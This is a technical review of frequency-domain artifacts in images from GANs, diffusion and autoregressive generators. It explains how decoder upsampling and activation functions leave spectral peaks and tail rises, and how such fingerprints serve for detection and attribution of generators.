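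In an image 1,024 pixels wide, multiples of 1/8 fall on every 128th frequency. Along one axis, these are $k=128$, 256, 384 and 512 (the Nyquist frequency). The full two-dimensional spectrum has an 8-by-8 lattice of these points. One is the image's real average, and the other 63 are possible false peaks. A decoder that enlarges by a factor of four can produce only 15 false peaks, on every 256th frequency.

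However, some of the 8-times model's peaks may come from its training data, if the church photographs contain JPEG's 8-pixel grid. Corvi and colleagues found that LSUN's bedroom photographs were all JPEG files compressed at quality 75, and that diffusion models trained on them reproduced this grid.

Mandelli and colleagues passed uncompressed photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The average spectrum of the reconstructions had peaks, which could not have been copied from a JPEG grid because the originals had none. The peaks were weaker than those in images that the same model had generated from scratch.

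*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) also reports that photos reconstructed by an autoencoder acquire the high-frequency features of images from the generator that uses that autoencoder, and that these features differ between autoencoders. Several generators can share an autoencoder, so the trace may identify the autoencoder better than the generator.

### How an image can have both too little power and too much

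The two effects coexist because the loss is spread over most high frequencies, while the peaks occupy very few. The spectrum of a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image has more than a million coefficients, and a decoder that upsamples by a factor of 8 in each dimension can produce false peaks at only 63 of them.

A radial spectrum can show a clear shortfall in power while the two-dimensional spectrum of the same images shows bright points. Nebioglu and colleagues found both effects in images edited with latent diffusion models. The two can occur together because peaks can occur at so few coefficients, only 34 of the roughly 618,000 between 0.25 and 0.5 cycles per pixel. If a decoder removed 37% of the total power in that band, each of those peaks would need about 6,700 times the power of an average coefficient to make up for the loss.

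The peaks at multiples of 1/8 show that real decoders don't minimize squared error perfectly. The proof's inequality holds at every frequency, so a decoder that did would have no excess power there. As with the checkerboards in GAN images, the pattern is too faint to affect the training loss much.

In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the radial spectrum of photos reconstructed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder falls, then rises near the highest frequencies by about 38% from its lowest point. The real photos showed almost no such rise. A decoder's output can therefore seem to have too much or too little fine detail, depending on which frequencies a researcher measures.

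### Separating the decoder from the diffusion process

In a fully generated image, the decoder's trace overlaps with that of the diffusion process. Researchers can separate the two using inpainting, which replaces a selected part of a photograph with generated content. A latent diffusion model encodes the whole photograph, generates a new code for the selected part, and decodes everything. The decoder therefore redraws every pixel of the background, even though the background looks untouched.

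Nebioglu and colleagues built 30,000 sets of three images: an original photograph, an inpainted version, and the inpainted version with the original background pixels copied back in. They saved all three with the same JPEG settings so that file format couldn't explain any difference.

The background of the inpainted images differed from the original mainly in its spectrum. A linear classifier given only the background's radial spectrum separated inpainted images from real ones with an AUC of 0.94. The AUC was 0.61 with color statistics and 0.66 with texture statistics.

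The next test measured how far the background's spectrum had moved from the original after each stage of inpainting.

| Stage | Distance from the original | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only | 17.9 | 97.3% |
| Diffusion process added, background code held fixed | 18.2 | 98.9% |
| Full inpainting | 18.4 | 100% |

The autoencoder alone reproduced 97.3% of the shift, and the diffusion process added only 1.6 percentage points. These distances don't strictly divide the shift by cause, because two spectra can be equally far from the original in different ways. But the pixels support the same conclusion, since the autoencoder's error in the background had a correlation of 0.72 with the change that full inpainting made there.

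The 97.3% figure applies only to areas that the model was supposed to leave unchanged. It isn't the decoder's share of the trace in a fully generated image, where the diffusion process produces the entire code.

Restoring the original background in inpainted images reduced their spectral difference from real photographs, measured over the whole image, by 92% for indoor scenes but only 16% for faces. The restored background was identical to the original, so the remaining difference must have come from the edited area or its border.

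A detector can respond to the decoder's trace even if an image contains no generated content. The detector Corvi2023, which relies on frequency traces, flagged 1% of original photographs as fake and 91% of reconstructed ones. When Nebioglu and colleagues put the original content back into the edited area but kept the decoded background, the detector still flagged 88% of the images. When they instead kept the generated content and restored the original background, it flagged 11%.

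The trace therefore shows that a decoder has processed an image, not that a model invented what it depicts. Mandelli and colleagues warn that people can exploit this by "laundering" a real photograph, passing it through an autoencoder to make it look synthetic. Harmful but genuine material could then escape attention. An ordinary editing tool could accidentally leave the same trace if it runs the whole picture through an autoencoder.

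The amount of damage varies between models. Nebioglu and colleagues scored how much each inpainting system disturbed the background, and found 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.18 for SDXL and 1.63 for FLUX.1. RePaint, which works directly on pixels and keeps the original background, scored zero. FLUX.1's larger latent code probably helps, but SDXL scored lower than Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same number of values at each position, so size can't be the only factor.

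### Peaks in newer generators

Decoder peaks persisted as image quality improved. In 2025, Mandelli and colleagues found strong peaks in the averaged spectra of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3, with a different pattern for each generator.

The peaks in Stable Diffusion 3.5 images don't all fit the rule that Corvi and colleagues observed. Mandelli and colleagues' simple detector, which averages the power on a grid of frequencies, caught 59% of the model's images with a grid of multiples of 1/8 and 97% with multiples of 1/16. Removing all the power at multiples of 1/8 lowered the detection rate of the 1/16 grid by only 15%. Much of the excess power must therefore lie at odd multiples of 1/16, which correspond to a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels.

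The model's decoder enlarges the code by a factor of only eight in width and height. Its convolutional layers apply the same operation at every position, so they can pass on a 16-pixel pattern but are unlikely to create one. The pattern may come from the diffusion network, a transformer that processes the code in blocks of 2 by 2 positions. Each block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the image.

Results for reconstructed photos, which bypass the diffusion network, are consistent with this explanation. For these photos, removing the multiples of 1/8 lowered the detection rate of the 1/16 grid by 77%. A contribution from the diffusion network would also explain why their peaks are weaker. But these are inferences from detection rates, and comparing peak heights directly would be a better test.

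Evidence on the commercial generators of 2026 is thinner. *Mi-Ripple* (Chen, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured how far the highest peak in the spectrum of an image's smooth parts rose above the typical level at the same distance from the spectrum's center. On a logarithmic scale, the median was 1.73 for photographs, 4.61 for OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and 4.17 for a preview of Google's Gemini image model. These medians come from only three photographs and five images per generator. One photograph reached 3.12 because of JPEG blocks and repeated structures in the scene.

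The peaks also depended on how the researchers obtained the images. A desktop application advertised as using OpenAI's model produced no detectable grid in 20 images at 1,280 by 720 pixels, but produced one in all six images at 1,536 by 1,024. Another access route, run by the researchers' institution, produced a grid in all 43 images. Chen, Xu and Wang caution that a spectrum alone can't show whether a grid comes from the generator, resizing or a watermark.

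They also analyzed a public collection in which each image editor repeatedly modified the same photograph, starting each time from its own previous output. For edits made in separate chats, the table shows the most common repeat distance over ten edits and the strength of the repetition in the autocorrelation. That strength was about 0.05 for the original photograph.

| Editor | Pattern repeats every | Edits with this distance | Strength, first to last edit |
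|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 5 pixels, vertically | 10 of 10 | 0.19 → 0.65 |
| Qwen 2511 | 6 pixels, horizontally | 10 of 10 | 0.43 → 0.46 |
| Nano Banana 2 Fast | 8 pixels, horizontally | 8 of 10 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 5 pixels, horizontally | 6 of 10 | 0.07 → 0.25 |
| Flux.2 Max | 5 pixels, vertically | 5 of 10 | 0.05 → 0.59 |
| GPT | 6 pixels, vertically (weak) | 6 of 10 | 0.07 → 0.06 |

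Only the 8-pixel distance clearly fits a decoder that doubles its grid several times. The search excluded shifts of four pixels or less, so a distance of six may come from a pattern that repeats every two or three pixels. A distance of five is harder to explain by doubling. Resizing after decoding could produce it, for example by stretching a 4-pixel pattern by 25%. With one starting photograph and undisclosed processing, the data aren't enough to establish the cause.

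The newest generators don't all lose fine detail either. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro produced scientific illustrations with more high-frequency power than real ones, and that the gap was largest at the highest frequencies. The real illustrations included scans, which are often soft, while the generated ones had a crisp textbook style, so some of the difference may come from the comparison images rather than the decoder.

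The loss argument also applies to autoregressive models with a visual decoder, because it doesn't depend on how a model produces the code. A codebook makes the limit stricter. With 16,384 entries, for instance, each position of the code can hold at most 14 bits.

*Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) notes that LlamaGen, an openly available autoregressive model, shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 16. If the rule for peaks holds, its decoder should leave peaks at multiples of 1/16 cycle per pixel, or every 64th frequency in a 1,024-pixel image. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that images from autoregressive models also have the upturn at the end of the radial spectrum, but a radial average can't confirm the positions of individual peaks.

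## Do activation functions leave a trace common to all generators?

The upturn at the end of the radial spectrum appears in images from GANs, latent diffusion models and autoregressive models, although these generators upsample in different ways. They all apply activation functions, such as ReLU, to each value separately. Activations can add fine detail that wasn't in a layer's input, and in 2026 Li and colleagues proposed that this causes the upturn. Their experiments show that the upturn depends on activations in the autoencoders they tested, but don't rule out a contribution from upsampling.

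### How an activation creates new frequencies

A convolution can't create a frequency that its input lacks. It multiplies each Fourier coefficient of the input by the filter's response, $Y(k)=H(k)X(k)$, so if $X(k)$ is zero, $Y(k)$ is zero too.

Activations have no such limit, as squaring a wave shows:

$$\cos^2(kx)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2kx)$$

The input has one frequency, $k$. The output has an average and a wave at twice the frequency, called the second harmonic.

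A grid of 256 samples can represent waves of up to 128 cycles, the Nyquist frequency. Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, so a wave with 40 cycles becomes one with 80, which is within the limit, but a wave with 100 cycles becomes one with 200. At the sample points, that wave has the same values as one with 256 − 200 = 56 cycles, so the output contains a false, coarser pattern.

Squaring a mixture of two waves produces new waves at double each frequency and at the sum and difference of the two frequencies. For example, waves with 40 and 30 cycles give new ones with 80, 60, 70 and 10. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Synthesizing InSAR Patches* (2020), which concerns satellite radar images, describes both effects and reports that ReLU spreads power over a wider range of frequencies than two smoother activations, sigmoid and tanh.

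ReLU puts a sharp corner in a wave where it cuts off the negative values, which creates an endless series of harmonics:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos\theta+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta-\frac{2}{15\pi}\cos4\theta+\frac{2}{35\pi}\cos6\theta-\dots$$

With ReLU, even the 40-cycle wave causes aliasing. Its second harmonic fits on the grid, but the fourth, at 160 cycles, folds back to 96, and the sixth, at 240, folds back to 16. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) shows that smooth activations such as Swish also add high frequencies, but these weaken much faster. It also notes that the effect requires inputs of both signs. ReLU leaves a signal unchanged if all its values are positive.

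### Filtering around each activation in StyleGAN3

*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) treated this aliasing as a design fault. In videos made with StyleGAN2, hair and fur tended to stay at fixed pixel positions while the head moved. This happened because aliasing gives the network information about the position of the pixel grid, and training amplifies even very faint aliasing.

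The 100-cycle example shows why a false pattern can't follow an object. If the input moves by a tenth of a pixel, a real pattern moves with it, but the false 56-cycle wave moves about 0.36 pixels in the opposite direction.

StyleGAN3 prevents most of this by surrounding each activation with filters:

1. Enlarge the grid twofold with a high-quality interpolation filter.
2. Apply the activation on the finer grid.
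3. Filter out the frequencies that the original grid can't hold.
4. Return to the original grid.

In the example, the finer grid has 512 samples and can hold up to 256 cycles. The harmonic at 200 now fits, and the filter removes it before it can fold back. ReLU's fourth harmonic, at 400 cycles, still folds back to 112 and passes the filter, though it has only a fifth of the second harmonic's strength. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out that no finite enlargement fully prevents aliasing with ReLU. It proposes polynomial activations instead, since a polynomial of degree $d$ raises the highest frequency at most $d$-fold.

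Karras and colleagues measured the benefit by shifting the generator's input and comparing the new image with a shifted copy of the old one. The table gives the agreement in decibels for one version of StyleGAN3, trained on 256-pixel faces. Their videos looked good at values above about 50 decibels.

| Enlargement around each activation | Agreement after a shift | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 dB | 4.38 |
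| Twofold | 66.7 dB | 4.50 |
| Fourfold | 74.2 dB | 4.57 |

Twofold enlargement reduced the squared error about 470-fold, while the FID became slightly worse. With all the changes, hair and fur moved with the surfaces they belonged to. On FFHQ at 1,024 pixels, two versions of StyleGAN3 had FIDs of 2.79 and 3.07, compared with 2.70 for StyleGAN2. They took 42% and 103% more computing time to train, respectively.

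StyleGAN3's average spectrum over 70,000 images was also close to the training photographs', including along the diagonal. Karras and colleagues compared it with the spectra of two other GANs but not with StyleGAN2's, so the plots don't show how much the filtering contributed. Corvi and colleagues later found that StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 both reproduced FFHQ's directional spectrum fairly well. Filtering may therefore matter less for the average spectrum than for motion, although FFHQ's interpolated photographs are unusually easy to match.

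The filtering is weakest at the highest frequencies of the final image. To keep images crisp, the last two layers use filters whose cutoff is exactly the Nyquist frequency. These filters only halve the strength of a false wave just beyond the cutoff.

*Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same method to latent diffusion, with twofold enlargement around every activation in the autoencoder and the denoising network except those in the last layer.

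### A rise at the end of the spectrum

Li and colleagues measure the upturn by comparing the end of an image's radial spectrum $S$ with the lowest point in its tail:

$$\Delta=\log_{10}S(1)-\min_{\rho\ge\rho_0}\log_{10}S(\rho)$$

Here $\rho$ is frequency on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tail begins at $\rho_0$, which is 0.7 in their plots. $\Delta$ is zero if the curve falls all the way to the end, and about 0.3 if power doubles after the lowest point.

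Every family of generator in the comparison had a rise, while real photographs had almost none. However, the diffusion models cited for this comparison are latent diffusion models and Midjourney, whose developer hasn't published its design, so it is unclear whether diffusion models that work directly on pixels share the rise.

$\Delta$ compares a spectrum only with itself, so a rise is consistent with the finding of Ricker and colleagues that diffusion images have too little high-frequency power. Suppose a generated image has a fifth of a photograph's power near the end of the spectrum. If its power then rises by 38% while the photograph's stays level, the generated image still has less than a third of the photograph's power.

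Li and colleagues attribute the rise to harmonics that build up from layer to layer. They model a decoder as a chain of convolutions, each followed by an activation. They prove that if the activation is a polynomial of degree $d$, an input with frequencies up to $M$ gives an output with frequencies up to exactly $dM$. The next convolution can strengthen or weaken the new waves, and the next activation raises the limit again. If each activation squares its input, a wave with 5 cycles produces waves with up to 10, 20 and 40 cycles after one, two and three layers.

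They also calculate how much power reaches the end of the chain. For squaring and three layers, with a starting frequency $k_0$,

$$|X_3(8k_0)|^2\;\propto\;|H_1(k_0)|^{16}\,|H_2(2k_0)|^{8}\,|H_3(4k_0)|^{4}$$

where $H_1$, $H_2$ and $H_3$ are the responses of the three filters. Halving the first filter's response cuts the final power by a factor of 65,536. Harmonics can therefore reach high frequencies, but whether they do so in a particular network depends on its filters. Li and colleagues acknowledge this.

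The model also has no pixel grid. In a real decoder, a frequency that keeps doubling soon passes the Nyquist frequency and folds back, possibly far from the tail of the spectrum, as 200 cycles folded back to 56. The theorems therefore don't explain why the extra power should collect in the tail.

Cameras also apply nonlinear operations, such as gamma correction, which adjusts brightness along a curve. Li and colleagues argue that photographs lack the rise because cameras don't repeat such operations through a series of learned layers.

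### Removing the activations

The main evidence comes from changing Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Li and colleagues fed it photographs and pink noise, which is random noise whose power falls with frequency much as a photograph's does. The pink noise had no rise, so any rise in the output came from the network. The table gives $\Delta$ for the output.

| Autoencoder | Pink noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
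| Trained, unchanged | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Trained, activations removed | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random weights, activations kept | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Removing the activations almost eliminated the rise in power. With random weights, the rise fell from 32% to 10% for pink noise and from 38% to 15% for photographs. Li and colleagues got similar results with eight other autoencoders and tokenizers (the encoder and decoder pairs of autoregressive models).

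The filters were trained with the activations in place, so removing them probably leaves a network that no longer reproduces its input, and its spectrum could change for that reason alone. Replacing the original activation, SiLU (a form of Swish), with ReLU also creates a mismatch with the trained filters, but it strengthened the rise. This fits the harmonic explanation, since ReLU's harmonics weaken more slowly.

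### Harmonics or upsampling?

The experiments show that these autoencoders need activations to produce the rise, but upsampling may still be involved. The experiment on the audio network Demucs suggests that activations can raise the average that upsampling copies to the Nyquist frequency, so removing the activations from an image decoder could reduce an upsampling artifact.

Li and colleagues respond that the rise also occurs in generators whose last upsampling step doesn't insert zeros. This is evidence that the rise isn't simply a checkerboard from zero insertion, but Schwarz and colleagues found that sub-pixel convolution can leave a checkerboard too.

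Earlier results also cast doubt on whether every trained generator with activations has the rise. Most of Chandrasegaran and colleagues' GANs with interpolation in the last upsampling step had realistic tails despite their activations. However, a $\Delta$ of 0.14 is only 1.4 decibels, which is easy to miss by eye in a plot of the whole spectrum.

The theoretical model can't settle the question because it leaves out upsampling, attention, normalization and the shortcut connections between layers. Attention, which combines information from different parts of an image, can also create new frequencies because it multiplies values that vary from place to place.

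A more direct test would keep the activations and upsampling layers unchanged and add only StyleGAN3's filtering around each activation. If folded harmonics caused the rise, the rise should shrink.

### Where the frequency axis ends

The cause is also hard to identify because Li and colleagues do not say which frequency corresponds to $\rho=1$ on their "normalized" scale. It could be the corner of the two-dimensional spectrum, as in Schwarz and colleagues' work, or the Nyquist frequency for horizontal and vertical patterns.

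If $\rho=1$ is the corner of a 512-pixel image's spectrum, the last one-step-wide ring contains one coefficient, that of the checkerboard. A checkerboard with 38% more power than the lowest point in the tail would then account for the whole rise in the spectrum of the photographs that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reconstructed.

If $\rho=1$ is 0.5 cycles per pixel, the last ring contains about 1,600 coefficients. Isolated peaks at the horizontal and vertical Nyquist frequencies would each need roughly 300 times the average power to raise the ring's power by 38%. The increase more likely comes from extra power spread over many frequencies, which a broad mixture of harmonics might produce.

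### Compression and resizing

Li and colleagues compressed the reconstructed photos as JPEGs at quality settings of 90, 80, 70 and 60. Lower quality reduced the power in the tail, but the curve still turned upward at 60. They compared these files with the real photographs but didn't compress those to the same settings. JPEG's 8-pixel grid can add power at the Nyquist frequency, so some of the remaining rise could come from the compression.

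Resizing probably affects the tail more, because it changes which frequencies lie there. Halving an image's width and height removes everything above 0.25 cycles per pixel in either direction, including the original tail. Doubling them moves the old Nyquist frequency to the middle of the new range, and the shape of the new tail depends on the interpolation filter.

Li and colleagues tested how resizing affects the detector they built around the rise, but not how it affects the rise itself. They avoided strong compression and resampling when training the part of the detector that learns from the spectrum, because these can distort the tail.

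## What does a spectrum tell a developer about a generator's faults?

The same dip or rise in a spectrum can come from the upsampling layers, the activation functions, the training loss, the decoder or the training photographs, so a single spectrum rarely shows the cause. Developers can narrow it down by comparing sets of images that differ in only one respect.

### Finding the faulty part

For a latent diffusion model, the comparison takes five steps. For a GAN or a pixel diffusion model, the first four are enough.

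1. Collect about 1,000 generated images and 1,000 photographs of the same subjects. The photographs should come from the generator's own training set, as they did in the comparisons by Corvi and colleagues.
2. Give both sets the same size, crop and file format, and avoid JPEG.
3. Average the radial spectra of the complete images to see where power is missing or excessive. Lin and colleagues first convert each image to brightness values and fade out its borders.
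4. Subtract a denoised copy from each image, then average the two-dimensional spectra of the residuals to look for peaks.
5. Pass the photographs through the autoencoder and repeat steps 3 and 4 on the reconstructed photos.

Step 5 separates the autoencoder's faults from those of the denoiser, the network that runs the diffusion process. At each frequency, the total error is the sum of two parts:

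$$\log\frac{S_{\text{gen}}}{S_{\text{real}}}=\log\frac{S_{\text{rec}}}{S_{\text{real}}}+\log\frac{S_{\text{gen}}}{S_{\text{rec}}}$$

The first part compares reconstructed photos with the originals, so it measures the autoencoder's effect. The second measures what changes when the denoiser supplies the code.

For example, Lin and colleagues tested PixArt-α and measured an exponent $\alpha$ of 2.19 for photographs, 2.48 for photographs after they passed through the autoencoder, and 2.72 for generated images. The autoencoder therefore accounts for 0.29 of the total rise of 0.53, or 55%, and the denoiser for the other 0.24. But the images in PixArt-α's last round of training came from a different collection than the photographs in the comparison, so part of the 0.24 may come from a difference in subject or style.

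In *Explainable Artifacts for Synthetic Western Blot Source Attribution*, Cardenuto, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) make peaks clearer by cutting each residual into patches and averaging the patches' spectra. This works because an object affects only some patches, while a generator's pattern runs through all of them.

The other refinement depends on the order of averaging. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) averages 1,000 residuals first and then takes the Fourier transform, so a pattern survives only if it falls on the same pixels in every image. Dividing that result by the ordinary averaged spectrum gives a useful ratio:

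$$\gamma(k,l)=\frac{\left|\frac1I\sum_i X_i(k,l)\right|^2}{\frac1I\sum_i\left|X_i(k,l)\right|^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if every image contains the same wave in the same position, and about $1/I$ if the positions are random. A high value means the pattern is tied to the pixel grid, as upsampling artifacts and JPEG blocks are. A low value suggests that the pattern comes from the subject matter, such as window blinds in many of the images.

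The table lists common symptoms and a test for each likely cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Regular peaks in generated images and reconstructed photos | Upsampling in the decoder | Reconstruct uncompressed photos and check that the peaks remain |
| Peaks at multiples of 1/8 in generated images and training photos, but not in reconstructions of uncompressed photos | JPEG grid learned from the training data | Train the same model on uncompressed images |
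| Peaks in generated images only | Block structure of a diffusion transformer | Change the block size, or look for peaks in the generated codes |
| One peak, at the Nyquist frequency | Last upsampling layer, or the first layer of a GAN's discriminator | Replace one layer at a time |
| Too little fine detail in reconstructed photos | Small code, or a decoder that averages over possible textures | Enlarge the code, or retrain the decoder |
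| Too little fine detail in generated images only | Training loss or last sampling steps | Take more sampling steps, then change the loss |
| Radial spectrum that turns upward at its end | Activation functions, or a checkerboard | Inspect the corners of the two-dimensional spectrum, then filter around the activations |
| Pattern that repeats every five or six pixels | Resizing after generation | Analyze the generator's original output |

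### Compression grids learned from training data

A generator can also reproduce a fault in its training photographs. Corvi and colleagues compared versions of two generators, ADM and a latent diffusion model, trained on different datasets. The versions trained on LSUN's bedroom images, which are all JPEGs of quality 75, produced images with a regular grid in the autocorrelation of their residuals. Real photographs show the same grid after compression at that quality. The same architectures didn't produce the grid when trained on ImageNet, where it is barely visible, so the architecture can't be the cause.

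Ricker and colleagues saw almost no peaks in the spectra of ADM's bedroom images. The two findings are compatible if the learned grid is faint, because an autocorrelation can reveal a pattern whose spectral peaks are too weak to see.

Changing the upsampling layers won't remove a grid learned from the training data, because the network is accurately reproducing that data. Corvi and colleagues link the problem to datasets with little variety. ImageNet's photographs vary in size, and resizing them for training probably breaks up most of the grid.

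### Middle frequencies and diagonals

Generated images also differ from photographs well below the highest frequencies. Corvi and colleagues found that, between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per pixel, the radial spectra of most generators' images departed from the power law that the training photographs followed. The photographs usually had more power at middle frequencies. These errors cover broad bands, so isolated upsampling peaks can't explain them. The generators apparently fail to learn the ordinary statistics of texture.

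Direction matters too, and detail along the diagonals was especially hard for the generators to reproduce. To measure this, Corvi and colleagues removed frequencies below 0.1 cycles per pixel and compared the remaining power in each direction $\theta$:

$$F(\theta)=\frac{\mu_{\text{gen}}(\theta)-\mu_{\text{real}}(\theta)}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{gen}}^2(\theta)+\sigma_{\text{real}}^2(\theta)}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over images and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between them. If the values are normally distributed, $F=1$ corresponds to an AUC of 0.84 for a detector that uses only that direction.

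The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Photographs have relatively little power along the diagonals, so training may do little to correct errors there, as it does with weak high frequencies. JiT's missing power also lay mainly in diagonal detail.

### Working out an unknown architecture

An analyst can use the peaks in a spectrum to estimate how much a generator's decoder enlarges its code, even if the developer has published nothing about the generator. The analyst writes each peak's frequency, in cycles per pixel, as a fraction and finds the lowest common denominator. For example, peaks at 1/4 and 3/8 have a common denominator of 8, so the pattern repeats every eight pixels. The most likely source is a decoder that enlarges each side of its code by a factor of eight, but the true factor may be larger because the decoder's filters can remove some of the peaks.

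Resizing can make this method give the wrong answer. Scaling an image by a factor $s$ divides every frequency by $s$, so shrinking an image from 1,024 to 768 pixels moves a peak from 1/8 to 1/6. An analyst who didn't know about the resizing would infer an enlargement factor of six instead of eight.

Peak positions also can't separate models that share a design. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 both enlarge their codes eightfold, so their peaks can fall at the same frequencies. To distinguish them, an analyst has to use peak heights and other traces, which depend on the trained weights.

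### Attributing images to a generator

The combined traces of one generator are known as its fingerprint. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018), by Marra and colleagues, used a method much like the one that links photographs to individual cameras. It treats the residual of image $i$ as a fixed fingerprint plus random noise, $R_i=F+W_i$, and estimates the fingerprint by averaging:

$$\hat F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i$$

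Averaging 512 residuals reduces the noise by a factor of about 23. With that many residuals, the fingerprint estimates for two GANs had settled into stable, nearly periodic patterns. A new image could then be attributed to the GAN whose fingerprint correlated better with the image's residual.

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained a neural network to recognise an image's source. Even minor differences in training gave GANs distinguishable fingerprints. The fingerprints persisted in separate frequency bands and in small patches of an image, so they consisted of more than a few spectral peaks.

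Results since then depend heavily on whether the candidates include the true source. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) distinguishes closed-set attribution, which assumes that a known generator made the image, from open-set attribution, which must also recognise images from unknown generators.

Closed-set classifiers, which are tested only on sources they were trained on, can be very accurate. Cardenuto and colleagues studied Western blots, laboratory images that show protein levels and often appear in fraudulent papers. A classifier using features from spectral peaks distinguished between four generators and genuine blots with a balanced accuracy of 99.6%. When they trained a classifier only on genuine blots and used it to detect synthetic ones, balanced accuracy fell to about 86%, even with the best threshold chosen afterward.

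Results for general image generators show a similar contrast. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) reports nearly 100% accuracy on known generators in every test split but one, where it was 89.8%. A competing method in the same comparison averaged 93.8% on known generators, but its AUC was only 0.61 when the test included unknown ones. Most open-set research has used GANs, which *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) describes as easier than diffusion models and commercial systems.

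*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. Its method, LineagePrint, takes a set of images from one source, averages their features from a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, and compares the average with those of registered generators. With eight images per set, it distinguished 29 unregistered models from 12 registered ones with an AUC of 0.89, averaged over ten kinds of image processing. With a single image, the AUC was 0.63.

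The result also depends on whether the reference images have gone through the same processing as the images being tested. When they had, the method wrongly flagged 2% of the sets from registered generators and correctly flagged 66% of the sets from unregistered ones. With unprocessed reference images, the false alarm rate rose to 35%.

Even a close match may point to a model related to the true source, since many generators are modified versions of a few base models. Chen and colleagues used sets of 16 images to test how well the fingerprint survives such changes.

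- Lightly modified versions and blends of models matched their base model in 551 of 576 sets.
- Versions retrained toward a distinct visual style, such as anime, matched it in only 1 of 360 sets.
- Playground v2 has the same architecture and autoencoder as SDXL, but its developers trained it from scratch. Its fingerprint was about as far from SDXL's family as from those of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2.
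- When the researchers decoded Stable Diffusion 1.5's codes with version 2.1's decoder, all 24 sets matched version 2.1.

The decoder mattered much less for newer models. SDXL, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 were still matched to their own families in at least 19 of 24 sets after their images passed through another family's autoencoder. The method's resizing may explain the difference. It shrinks every image to 256 pixels. For a 1,024-pixel image, SDXL's usual size, this removes all frequencies above 1/8 cycle per pixel, including nearly all of the decoder's possible peaks. Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually makes 512-pixel images, which lose less. LineagePrint therefore probably relies partly on coarser traces. Chen and colleagues found that the generators' average images differed mainly in overall brightness.

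Attribution is therefore fairly reliable for a batch of images that share one source and a known processing history, but weak for a single image of unknown history. The false alarm rate also rose to about 26% when two of the eight images in a batch came from another generator.

### Codes that a diffusion model can learn

Spectra also help developers design autoencoders, because a latent code has a spectrum just as an image does. Skorokhodov, Girish and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders*, found that the codes of widely used autoencoders have much stronger high frequencies than photographs do. The excess grew with the number of values at each position, although more values improve reconstruction. It also grew when training pushed the codes harder toward a bell-shaped distribution, because that training adds random noise to them.

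A flat spectrum removes the advantage of generating coarse structure first. In photographs, a pattern 16 times finer has a signal-to-noise ratio 256 times lower. If a code's power falls only as $1/f$, the ratio is 16 times lower, and if the code's spectrum is flat, the ratio is the same for both patterns. Noise then hides coarse and fine patterns at the same time, so the denoiser has no clear layout to guide it when it adds detail.

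Skorokhodov and colleagues added a second reconstruction term to the autoencoder's loss:

$$\mathcal L=d\big(x,D(z)\big)+0.25\,d\big(\tilde x,D(\tilde z)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $d$ measures the difference between two images, and $\tilde x$ and $\tilde z$ are shrunken copies of the image and its code. The decoder must turn a shrunken code into a shrunken image, which discourages the autoencoder from storing coarse structure in the code's high frequencies.

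They then trained diffusion transformers of several sizes on the codes. The control autoencoder had the same extra training without the new term. The table gives the FID of the generated images.

| Autoencoder and diffusion model | Original | Extra training only | With the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, small | 25.41 | 30.51 | 18.06 |
| FLUX, medium | 12.42 | 14.48 | 9.61 |
| FLUX, large | 12.21 | 10.62 | 9.85 |
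| Cosmos, small | 11.69 | 13.59 | 11.85 |

For the large model, the new term improved the FID by 19% over the original but only 7% over the control. With the Cosmos autoencoder, it merely undid the harm from the extra training.

In *Spectrum Matching*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) aim for a code whose spectrum follows a flatter power law than a photograph's, with an exponent lower by about 1. They also tested a method in which the decoder must reproduce a blurred image from an equally blurred code, so that each frequency band of the code describes the same band of the image. On CelebA faces, the FID was 6.63 with the ordinary autoencoder, 5.91 with the target spectrum, 4.44 with the blurring method and 4.48 with both. How a code distributes information over its frequencies therefore seems to matter more than the shape of its spectrum, although the blurring method also flattened the spectrum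 without an explicit target for it.

High frequencies in a code can also be too weak. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces*, argue that this happens in codes with many values per position, where the decoder needs high frequencies for detail but the encoder underrepresents them. They therefore start the diffusion model's training on slightly blurred photographs, whose codes they found to have stronger high frequencies. This lowered the FID by 4.4 to 14.1 with three autoencoders. Both this method and Skorokhodov's can be seen as ways to match the denoiser to the decoder. Skorokhodov's makes the decoder depend less on the code's fine detail, while Lai's leaves the decoder unchanged and helps the denoiser learn that detail.

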